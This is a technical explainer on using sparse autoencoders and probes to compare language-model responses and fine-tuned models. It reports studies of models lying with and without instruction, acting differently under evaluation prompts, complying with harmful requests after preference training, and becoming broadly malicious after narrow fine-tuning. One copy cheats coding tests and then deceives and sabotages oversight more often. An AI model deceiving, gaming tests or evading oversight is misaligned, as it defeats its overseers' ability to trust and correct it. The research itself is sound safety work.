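where $a_{ij}^+$ and $a_{ij}^-$ are the feature's pooled strengths in the warm and neutral replies, $n_j^+$ and $n_j^-$ are the lengths of the replies, and $e_{ij}$ is what the regression cannot explain. The coefficient $\gamma_i$ captures the effect of length, and $\beta_i$ estimates the difference that would remain if the two replies were equally long. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* applies a similar correction and calls it imperfect, since it works only if the regression has learned the true relationship with length. If nearly every warm reply is longer than its neutral partner, few pairs are close to equal length, and $\beta_i$ is mostly extrapolation.

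### Other differences between the sets

Conversations in found data, which nobody designed for the comparison, can differ in many ways at once. In a sample of the Pile, a large collection of web text and other documents, Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers tended to occur alongside features for software. The texts were in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites and a major source for the Pile. Someone comparing questions and answers with ordinary prose in the Pile would find software features near the top of the ranking. Comparisons of reasoning traces with general web text have the same weakness, because the traces differ in subject and layout as well as in reasoning.

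Format can also matter within a topic. A warm reply may contain fewer headings, bullet points and code blocks, each of which has its own features. Small differences in language are easy to overlook. If one set has a few percent more Spanish conversations than the other, the score of a feature for Spanish directly reflects that imbalance, because the feature is active in nearly all Spanish conversations and almost none of the rest.

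If the two sets differ in who is speaking, features for the user's turn enter the ranking, as in Goodfire's joke example. The number of turns also matters, because a six-turn conversation contains more text, special tokens and references to earlier messages than a two-turn one. Comparing only replies at the same turn number removes most of this difference, although the history before that turn can still differ.

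A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can influence every later activation, even when the researcher records only reply tokens. If one model wrote the warm replies and another wrote the neutral ones, the ranking will reflect differences in the models' vocabulary, layout and knowledge as well as warmth. Giving both models the same prompts keeps the topics equal but doesn't remove these differences.

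### Designs for matched sets

The easiest way to get pairs is to send each prompt to the same model twice, telling it to be warm the first time and neutral the second. Both replies then answer the same question from the same user after the same number of turns. But the instructions differ, and they may change more than warmth. A model told to be warm may also use more emoji, write longer replies or avoid bad news.

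A model instructed to lie may not do so. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions under two system prompts, one requiring honest answers and the other false ones. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the model was told to lie, it gave the correct answer anyway. A probe trained to tell the two conditions apart scored these examples just as high as the real lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 1.000 on answers where the model had lied and 0.998 on those where it had not. The probe evidently detected that the model had been told to lie. That might amount to detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar notes, but the probe may just as well be detecting the prompt.

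A researcher can avoid the instruction by sampling many replies to each prompt, having people or a language model rate their warmth, and pairing the warmest reply with the least warm one. Both replies then come from the same model and the same prompt. But if raters mistake length or politeness for warmth, the two sets will also differ in those. The contrast in warmth will also be weaker than with an instruction, since a model without one may never answer a maths question very warmly. If the researcher discards prompts whose replies hardly vary in warmth, the remaining prompts may be mostly about personal troubles, and the result will apply mainly to those.

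Rewriting gives closer control over the content. The researcher asks a language model to change only the tone of an existing reply. If only one set is rewritten, though, the comparison also reflects how the rewriting model writes. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with images in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They started from a neutral picture and edited it in both directions, for example to make a person happier and to make the same person sadder, with an instruction to keep the pose, framing and background. They then checked every pair by hand and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%. A researcher could do the same with chatbot replies by rewriting each one once in a warm tone and once in a neutral tone.

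Their text pairs were simpler. Both texts in a pair used the same template with one word changed, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Templates control almost everything, but they don't look much like real conversations, so anyone who finds a feature this way has to confirm it on natural replies.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter version with a control edit. Its prompts test whether a model matches a verb to its subject. Making the subject plural changes the correct verb, while making another noun plural does not. The second edit is the control, because a feature that responds equally to both is probably tracking plural nouns in general. All the prompts in a comparison have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. The paper also selects features with one set of templates and words and tests them with another,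 so a feature cannot pass the test just by responding to a familiar sentence. For warmth, a control edit could replace a sentence with a neutral one of the same length, to find features that respond to any rewriting.

Strict matching discards a lot of data. Wang and colleagues built pairs of word lists, with each list hinting at one of two related words without naming it. For "bank" and "treasury", both lists might include "money" and "finance", with "teller" only in the list for "bank" and "bonds" only in the list for "treasury". They rejected pairs that differed in length by more than two tokens, gave away the answer, repeated earlier pairs or failed other checks. About 130 of the 500 candidates for each pair of words survived. Filtering this heavily can also make the data less representative, because conversations that are easy to match may not be typical.

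When the conversations already exist and the researcher can't generate new ones, the options are to stratify or to reweight. Stratifying means sorting both sets by topic and comparing the feature's frequencies within each topic. The researcher can then average the differences, using the same weights $w_t$ for both sets:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_t w_t\left(f_{i,t}^+ - f_{i,t}^-\right)$$

Here $f_{i,t}^+$ and $f_{i,t}^-$ are the frequencies of feature $i$ among the warm and neutral replies on topic $t$, and the weights add up to one. For the coding example, the result is zero for any choice of weights.

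The correction reduces precision somewhat. With 1,000 replies in each set, and topics split 80–20 in one set and 20–80 in the other, discarding replies until the topics balance would leave 400 in each set. Giving the two topics equal weight keeps all the replies, but each reply on a set's less common topic then counts four times as much as each of its other replies, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 640 evenly weighted replies per set. If no warm replies are about coding, reweighting cannot help, because there is nothing to compare with the neutral coding replies.

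Both methods correct only for differences that someone has measured, and the topic categories may be too broad. Within coding, for example, the warm replies may go to beginners and the neutral ones to professionals, which would make features for basic programming appear to represent warmth.

Variation within both sets can help when matching is impractical. Kumar's probes for Gemma 3 27B fell to chance level when the model answered in unfamiliar styles. Kumar then trained new probes on the original data plus answers in the style of a pirate, an academic, a robot and a poet, with honest and deceptive examples in each style. These probes reached an average AUC of 0.983 on four other styles, including slang and sarcasm. Style no longer helped to separate honest from deceptive answers, so the probes had to rely on other differences. A researcher studying warmth could likewise use ten differently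 worded instructions and several models, each contributing equally to both sets, and favor features that separate the sets for every instruction and model.

### Instructed and uninstructed behavior

Researchers who make pairs with instructions assume that instructed behavior resembles the behavior developers want to explain, such as a chatbot being warm or dishonest when nobody has told it to be. Studies of lying have tested this assumption.

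In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell deceptive responses from truthful ones. In their scenarios, the system prompt contains a sensitive fact, such as a security breach, and a user asks a question to which that fact is relevant. Most of the lies in their test data came from models instructed to deceive. Only 271 of the 2,979 lies from Llama-3.1-8B and 122 of the 2,928 from Llama-3.3-70B arose without such an instruction. The probes had a high overall AUC, 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, but these figures reflect little of how well the probes detected uninstructed lies.

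The researchers then scored the two groups separately. To keep the scenario constant, they used a paired AUC, the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than the truthful response in the same scenario. The paired AUC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed ones, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they used, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

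One explanation is that the contrast captured the instruction and missed the lying, as in Kumar's experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard their result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle. Many worked by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. In one case, a model's "deceptive" and "truthful" responses used nearly the same words to tell a religious leader about explosives hidden in donation shipments, and their scores were within 0.01 of each other.

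The training data also complicate the first explanation. Some of the probes were trained on ready-made pairs in which a truthful and a deceptive response answered the same prompt, so recognizing an instruction would not have helped to separate them. These probes scored lower on uninstructed lies (0.54 and 0.53) than the probes trained on the model's own responses (0.61 and 0.72). How blatant the lies were therefore seems to explain much of the poor performance. In either case, a high score on instructed lies did not predict performance on uninstructed ones.

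Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two more directly in Llama-3.1-70B. Some system prompts told the model to lie, either by inventing something or by leaving something out, while others only gave it a reason to lie. Luikham computed a direction from honest to deceptive responses for each setting, then took the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. Instructed and spontaneous lying therefore have something in common, but most of each direction is specific to its setting.

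Probes also transferred better from uninstructed lies to instructed ones than the reverse. A probe trained on uninstructed lies identified instructed ones with 98% accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% on uninstructed ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. When the task was to classify the kind of lie, a probe trained on instructed lies correctly labeled only 16% of uninstructed inventions and 39% of omissions.

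Luikham suggests that the labels may explain the asymmetry. In the instructed data, the label came from the prompt, so a probe could succeed by using anything the prompt had changed. In the uninstructed data, a language model labeled each response after reading it. These labels were noisier, which may have made the probe less likely to rely on features of the setting. Differences between the prompts probably explain little of the result in the uninstructed data. Some scenarios could have made lying more likely, but a probe given only the last token of the prompt was right just 53% of the time on uninstructed lies, little better than guessing. The same check is useful whenever the prompts differ, because if a classifier can separate the two sets using the prompts alone, features on the replies may reflect the prompts.

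Luikham's 89% is far more encouraging than the near-chance scores from Hollinsworth and colleagues. But the two studies used different kinds of lies, and Luikham tested one model on scenarios invented by another, so 89% is not a safe estimate for other settings. For warmth, a practical approach is to find candidate features using instructed replies, which are easy to produce and give a strong contrast, and then test them on replies whose warmth varied without instruction. A feature that fails this test may represent being told to be kind rather than warmth.

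### Matching too much

Matching can also remove the difference that researchers want to study. Suppose warmth makes replies longer because warm replies add a consoling sentence and an offer of further help. In both sets, a feature for offers of help is active in 60% of long replies and 10% of short ones. If 80% of the warm replies and 20% of the neutral ones are long, the feature is active in 50% of the warm set and 20% of the neutral set. That difference disappears when the researcher compares replies of similar length.

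The arithmetic is the same as for the coding chats, but the conclusion is different. There, the user chose the topic before the model wrote anything, so the gap between coding and casual chats had nothing to do with warmth. Here, warmth led the model to offer help, and those offers made the replies longer, so removing the effect of length also removes part of the warmth. The researcher has to know where the imbalance came from, because the two cases look the same in the numbers.

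Matching on length also changes which replies are compared. Warm replies as short as typical neutral ones may be unusually terse, and neutral replies as long as typical warm ones may contain unusually detailed explanations. Differences between the matched sets may then reflect the amount of detail as well as warmth.

Length is not always part of warmth, however. In *EmPO* (2024), a study of training models to reply with empathy, the empathetic replies in the reference data averaged 65 characters, and replies from the model trained to prefer them averaged 63. An ordinary chat model averaged 152 characters, and 75 when asked for shorter messages. Only some of the human ratings of empathy correlated with length. If the trained model were compared with the ordinary one, most of the difference in length would reflect the ordinary model's tendency to write more, so matching on length would be reasonable.

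A rule of thumb is to match on whatever was settled before the reply began, such as the user's question, the language and the number of earlier turns, and to be careful about matching on anything that warmth could change. For length, the researcher can report the difference both with and without matching. The unmatched figure describes how warm replies differ as people encounter them, and the matched figure shows how much of the difference remains when the replies are equally long.

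A separate comparison of long and short neutral replies can help the researcher interpret the gap between the two figures. If the feature for offers of help is no more common in the long replies than in the short ones, length alone does not activate it, and they have good reason to keep it on the list even if matching lowers its score.

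## What comparisons of model responses have found

Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as their reader model. They first tested whether ranking features by frequency could recover known differences, then applied the method to real chatbots and training data.

### Recovering known differences

The tests with known tones and film genres gave average scores of 0.8 and 0.75, with some direct matches. The top feature for a casual tone was labeled as casual slang and informal speech and earned the full score of 1, while the top feature for an "imaginative" tone was about groups gathering to share stories and earned 0.

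The top feature for the "organized" tone, about transitions between questions and answers, scored 0.5 but may have been more accurate than that. The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers made the replies. In one, GPT-4o rewrote existing replies. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered prompts under a different system prompt for each tone, and the "organized" system prompt asked for answers in the form of an FAQ. If the second account is right, the feature described the replies better than the word "organized" did.

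The scoring may also be too generous in places. GPT-5 was instructed to use the closest match when it received several items, so one good label among the top five may have been enough for a high score.

A simpler method did about as well as the SAE. Jiang and colleagues also gave both sets to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the main difference in one sentence. Its answers scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones, although GPT-5 also did the scoring and may have favored its own wording. An SAE therefore seems to add little accuracy when two sets differ in one obvious way.

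### Comparing chatbots on the same prompts

For the open comparisons, Jiang and colleagues collected responses from ten models to the same 1,000 chat prompts, so the topics were the same for every model. They compared each of three models (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with the other nine, looking for features more common in its responses than in any other model's.

In the main results, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than any other model, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs being added to and removed from a carton, and its final question was how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentioned a basket, answered several possible versions of the question and asked for more context.

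GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often than any other model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 points more often. GPT-OSS-120B's responses also contained garbled characters 35 points more often, but the software that saved the responses may have introduced them, in which case the difference doesn't reflect how the model writes.

Two other comparisons involved closely related sets. One compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text whose language component is a further-trained version of Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-Next's responses were more often sarcastic (by 5 points) and more often contained odd remarks about "everybody" or "nobody" (by 8.6 points). After refusing one sexual request, for example, it added that nobody likes a dirty talker.

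The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, its responses showed more structured thinking (up 19 points) and more formal definitions in an academic tone (up 18 points). A system prompt telling the model that it was deployed in production had a similar effect. Step-by-step analysis became 22 points more common with the evaluation prompt and 18 points more common with the deployment prompt. Much of the change may therefore come from having any such system prompt, rather than from the model believing it is being tested. A comparison with an irrelevant system prompt could test this.

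Jiang and colleagues also looked for trends across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, by selecting features that became more frequent with every generation. Newer models gave more answers that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to offer personalized follow-ups. Another result suggested that newer models were more likely to personify objects during role-play. The researchers tested this on 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 personified objects almost every time. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because the new prompts had not been used to find the pattern.

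All these findings are only about the text. Llama would compute the same activations if a person had typed Grok-4's replies, so the findings cannot explain what inside Grok-4 makes it offer further help.

### Checking the hypotheses with a judge

For these comparisons, Jiang and colleagues relabelled up to 200 features whose frequencies differed by more than 3 points. Relabelling matters because the original labels came from other conversations. They then used a language model to condense the new labels into hypotheses, and instructed it to ignore any feature whose description did not fit its examples.

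Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each response had each of the proposed properties, answering "no" if unsure. The percentages above are based on these judgments.

The judge can make mistakes. Suppose it recognizes the property in a share $s$ of the responses that have it, and wrongly reports it in a share $u$ of those that do not. If the true frequencies in the two sets are $f^+$ and $f^-$, the measured difference is

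$$(s-u)(f^+ - f^-)$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $u = 0.05$, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 15. Equal error rates in both sets therefore only shrink a difference, but unequal rates can create one. If 10% of the responses in each set have the property, but the judge wrongly reports it in 15% of the other responses in one set and 5% in the other, it will find a false difference of 9 points.

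Grok-4 clearly seeks clarification more often than the other models, but the size of the difference also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. The main results list 20 points for clarifying ambiguities, while the full list has 45.6 points for asking for more context or details. The figures near 20 in the full list are for hypotheses about disclaimers and about acknowledging a misunderstanding.

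Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a difference above 1 percentage point, which is a low threshold. With 1,000 responses in each of two sets and a property found in 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The judge also checked the same responses that had produced the ranking, not held-out ones. These problems hardly matter for Grok-4's 46-point difference, but they do for some of the smaller findings, such as a 1.2-point difference in sarcastic agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

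### Doing the same with language models alone

A language model can also look for differences without an SAE. Jiang and colleagues built two baselines that do this, adapting an earlier method called VibeCheck. In both, a language model reads the responses to each prompt side by side and lists how they differ. One baseline then summarizes the lists, and the other sorts the differences into ten clusters and describes each cluster.

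The methods agreed on some of the largest differences. The clustering baseline also found Grok-4's closing invitations (46.1 points) and GPT-OSS-120B's tables (34.6 points), so these results don't depend on Llama's features. It found GPT-OSS-120B's "TL;DR" summaries (16.8 points), which are missing from the SAE's list. But its closest match to Gemini 2.5 Pro's enthusiastic openings had a difference of only 13 points, compared with 51 for the SAE's more specific description.

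On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the baselines' hypotheses did. A larger share of the SAE's hypotheses also passed the judge's check in the comparisons among ten models, but the shares were similar in the simpler comparisons. The SAE's hypotheses were usually about specific behaviors, such as asking a clarifying question, rather than broader ones like the baselines' "flawed reasoning".

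However, broad hypotheses can be the important ones. The summarizing baseline found that LLaVA-Next reasoned badly more often than Vicuna (by 5.3 points) and made more serious factual errors (by 2.3 points), but nothing on the SAE's list corresponds to either difference. A researcher who used only an SAE to study the warm but less reliable models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained could therefore find many features for warmth and still miss the errors. Using both methods seems best for that question.

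The SAE needed fewer tokens to produce its hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarizing baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among ten models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Much of the reduction in tokens in the first row comes from reuse. Llama processes each response once, and the researcher can then compare any model with the rest, while the baselines have to process the responses again for each of the three target models. With one target, the SAE would need roughly 2.8 million tokens and the baselines 8 or 9 million, about three times as many. The counts treat tokens processed by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as equal, although their prices may differ. Every method also requires further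 computation to check the hypotheses, and checking ten hypotheses against 10,000 responses takes 100,000 judgments.

### A phrase that Tulu-3 learned from its training data

The same features can reveal correlations between prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues measure how often features $i$ and $j$ occur together with normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

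Here $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares of texts with each feature, and $P(i,j)$ is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Most high-scoring pairs are unsurprising, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers look for high-scoring pairs with unrelated labels.

The method was tested by planting a few odd texts, such as Croatian messages full of emojis, in a collection of 10,000. The SAE recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the collection in ten batches was much less reliable. With 20 planted texts, it reported a planted correlation once in 40 chances (four correlations in each batch). With 100 planted texts, it did so 19 times.

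The researchers then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. When the researchers read the examples, they found that this was because many maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which was part of a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. The language-model baseline did not find this correlation.

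A model does not necessarily learn every correlation in its training data, and several properties of the prompts occurred together. Maths problems with the phrase also tended to have several parts and to involve a character, such as a person buying apples. The researchers therefore used templates to write new prompts that varied five candidate properties: subject (maths or coding), difficulty, use of LaTeX, number of parts (one or several), and whether a character appeared.

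Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the underlying model, never used it. Questions with several parts and a character triggered the phrase even in some coding tasks, and questions with one part and no character triggered it less often. Tulu-3 had therefore learned to associate the phrase with more than mathematics.

The experiment shows that certain properties of a prompt make Tulu-3 more likely to write the phrase, but not which of its internal features produce it.

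### Comparing the probabilities that two models assign

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compare models without collecting responses. They take about 80 million words of existing text and calculate the probability that each of two models gives to every word in its context. A separate model, Longformer, supplies an embedding of the word, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and use. Joining the embedding $e_w$ to the two probabilities gives

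$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,]$$

Tjuatja and Neubig then train an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors. The two probabilities would have little influence among 768 other numbers, so they scale the probabilities up to account for 70% of the vector's magnitude. A useful feature picks out words in similar contexts that one model predicts better than the other, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. They discard features for which the two models' probabilities differ little.

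Comparing features can reveal differences that an overall score doesn't show. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text worse overall than the original, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9. But 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them marked contexts where the chat version did better, including common phrases and narrative styles. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, but comparing them produced more distinguishing features than any other comparison.

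A model that predicts a string well in someone else's text may not write that string often itself. Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models write 500 texts each without a prompt. For eight strings suggested by the features, they tested whether the model that predicted the string better also wrote it more often. Six of the eight results were significant at the 5% level. Only three would be significant with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests (tabs and "https" for Llama, and commas for OLMo). The features seem to carry over to free writing, but the evidence covers only simple strings and two models.

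These results depend on the compared models' own probabilities, unlike a ranking of Llama's features on another model's replies. But they still describe outputs, and the SAE's features come from Longformer's embeddings, so the results don't identify the parts of either model that produce the difference.

### Chosen and rejected responses

Developers train chatbots on preference data, so the differences between chosen and rejected responses affect what the chatbots learn.

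Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven preference datasets. They subtracted the embedding of one response from that of the other and trained a small SAE on the differences, with 32 features, of which about four were active in each pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept a description only if it predicted the feature's values on new pairs. They then estimated each feature's relation to the choice with a logistic regression:

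$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\beta_j$ is its association with the choice, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included to adjust for length.

The datasets rewarded conflicting behavior. In LMArena, where users vote on chatbot responses, refusals were 31 points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore train a model both to refuse and not to refuse. In LMArena, formatting with headings, lists and bold text also made a response 19 points more likely to win.

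The way a dataset's responses were generated also limited what the comparison could find. The PRISM dataset has responses from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. The Community Alignment dataset has responses from one model instructed to express diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both responses in every pair have the same tone, analyzing people's choices can't show which tone they prefer.

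Movva and colleagues note that their features may not have caused people's choices. In a subset of Community Alignment, people explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. This makes it more plausible that the features reflect people's reasons, though people can be wrong about why they chose something.

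A model can learn from a difference even if it played no part in people's reasons. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain this with a standard result about training a model to maximize a reward while staying close to its original behavior. The best possible model is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the original. If one response has a reward higher by $\beta$ than another, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other. When chosen responses contain more flattery, the reward can include flattery whether or not anyone intended it.

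Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses used to train the OLMo models. They looked for SAE features that separated the two, then trained models on the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which describes the same research, predictions made before training explained 90% of the variation in what the models learned ($R^2 = 0.9$). Goodfire is building these methods into a commercial product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

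After training, models complied with harmful requests more often. The researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the chosen response accepted a fictional pretext for a dangerous question and the rejected one refused. The models also gave more links on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. One group of pairs favored detailed fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, says researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody would have written a test for the fish stories.

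Some effects appear only within one topic. For example, overall sycophancy hardly changed, but the trained model lavishly praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. A ranking over the whole dataset could easily miss this. Goodfire's tool for preference data ranks combinations of a topic and a group of features. By default, it subtracts the topic's average difference and the feature group's average difference from each combination's difference, so a combination ranks high when its difference is unusual for both the topic and the feature group.

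The researchers also planted known traits in 5% of the training prompts, including a habit of mentioning goblins. Goodfire reports that the method identified the goblin habit and that changes to the data or training removed it. However, Bhalla and colleagues obtained the direction for each planted trait from a separate synthetic dataset, so their results on suppressing the traits are stronger evidence about fixing known problems than about discovering unknown ones.

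Removing the suspect pairs and retraining is the most direct test of whether they taught a behavior. In a related experiment, Goodfire used a probe to find pairs that might have taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Training without those pairs reduced the behavior by 63%, and swapping their chosen and rejected labels reduced it by 78%. The pairs therefore contributed to the harmful compliance, but retraining does not establish that the model learned it through the probe's direction.

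## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also look for what training changed inside a model by keeping the conversations the same and swapping the model. They run identical prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset), split both sets of activations with the same SAE, and rank the features by how much their average strength changed:

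$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{before}}$$

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is one form of model diffing, the comparison of internal features in two related models. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm. A researcher could send the same messages from sad users with false beliefs to an original model and its warm version, and see which features are stronger in the warm version.

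Both versions of the model read the same text, so the two sets can't differ in topic, length or wording. Prompt tokens are informative here because the two versions compute different activations on them. If the researcher also includes each version's own replies, the texts differ again.

Everything that fine-tuning altered can affect the ranking, however. Training on bad medical advice may strengthen features for medicine and for confident answers as well as any feature for harmfulness. The usual control is a second copy of the model trained on good advice from the same field. Subtracting the control's change from the first model's change gives

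$$\left(\bar{z}_i^{\text{bad}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{orig}}\right) - \left(\bar{z}_i^{\text{good}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{orig}}\right) = \bar{z}_i^{\text{bad}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{good}}$$

so the researcher can compare the two fine-tuned copies directly. If a feature for medical terms rises by 0.5 in both, its score is zero. If a feature for villains rises by 0.3 after good advice and by 0.8 after bad advice, its score is 0.5. This second case does occur. In an early experiment with Llama and Qwen models, many features related to misbehavior grew stronger even after training on good medical advice, though less than after training on bad advice.

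Adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of how one fine-tuned model differs from the original, but it doesn't show whether another training run would have strengthened the same features. The researcher has to fine-tune several copies of the original model to find that out.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

The best-known use of this design concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begins to respond maliciously to unrelated prompts. In an example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

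The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. They trained other copies on correct code or advice. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A language model graded responses as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

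Their SAE had about 2.1 million features, 64 of which were active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which OpenAI later turned into a chat assistant, because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form before chat training. They then applied the SAE to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies.

The search had three steps:

1. They averaged each feature's strength over the 44 prompts, ranked the features by how much the average rose in nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
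2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest one that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent, and selected the ten features with the largest effect.

Adding any of the ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

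The ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd in the first step, so none of the nine features that rose the most made the final list. The size of the rise was useful for reducing 2.1 million features to 1,000, but a poor guide to which of those mattered. They could instead be ranked by a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect on the response.

The tenth-ranked feature had the strongest effect. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its peak strength distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to play a transgressive character from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this feature, the model answered in the style of a comically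 evil character, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model becomes malicious in general. One experiment directly supports the first half of this account. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's loss by strengthening this feature.

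### Predicting misalignment from the feature

Among the models trained on synthetic code and advice, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature's average strength on a single prompt was enough to classify them accurately, although the researchers measured this on the same models they had used to find the feature.

When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially stronger, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero, yet the feature was stronger in it than in its control. On other tests, this copy was more likely than the control to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

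A weakly active toxic persona feature doesn't show that a model is safe. Copies fine-tuned on human-written answers also gave some misaligned responses, even though the feature was not very active in them. This happened mostly after the copies had become somewhat incoherent. The researchers think it was a different phenomenon, so the feature may miss some kinds of misalignment.

It also helped that the researchers knew what they were looking for. They ranked features, chose steering strengths and measured the results using the same 44 prompts, which were likely to bring out the misbehavior. To test how much the ranking depended on these prompts, they repeated it with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten features were no longer in the top 1,000. A researcher who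 didn't already suspect misalignment could still have found the toxic persona feature by reading through the top hundred features in this new ranking and noticing that some looked worrying.

### Features that became weaker

Ranking features by how much they increased misses the ones that fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features that fell the most after training on bad advice. Many of the features that mattered were related to answers, explanations or advice, including one for planning advice and one for supportive advice between peers.

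The feature whose activation fell the most after fine-tuning was normally active on explanatory text. It was also the most active SAE feature on the token that opens the assistant's message, which suggests that it represents the assistant's role. Steering with this feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

Many of the features that best restored good behavior had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when suppressed in the original model, while steering the toxic and sarcastic persona features could either cause misalignment or reduce it, depending on the direction. OpenAI describes the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

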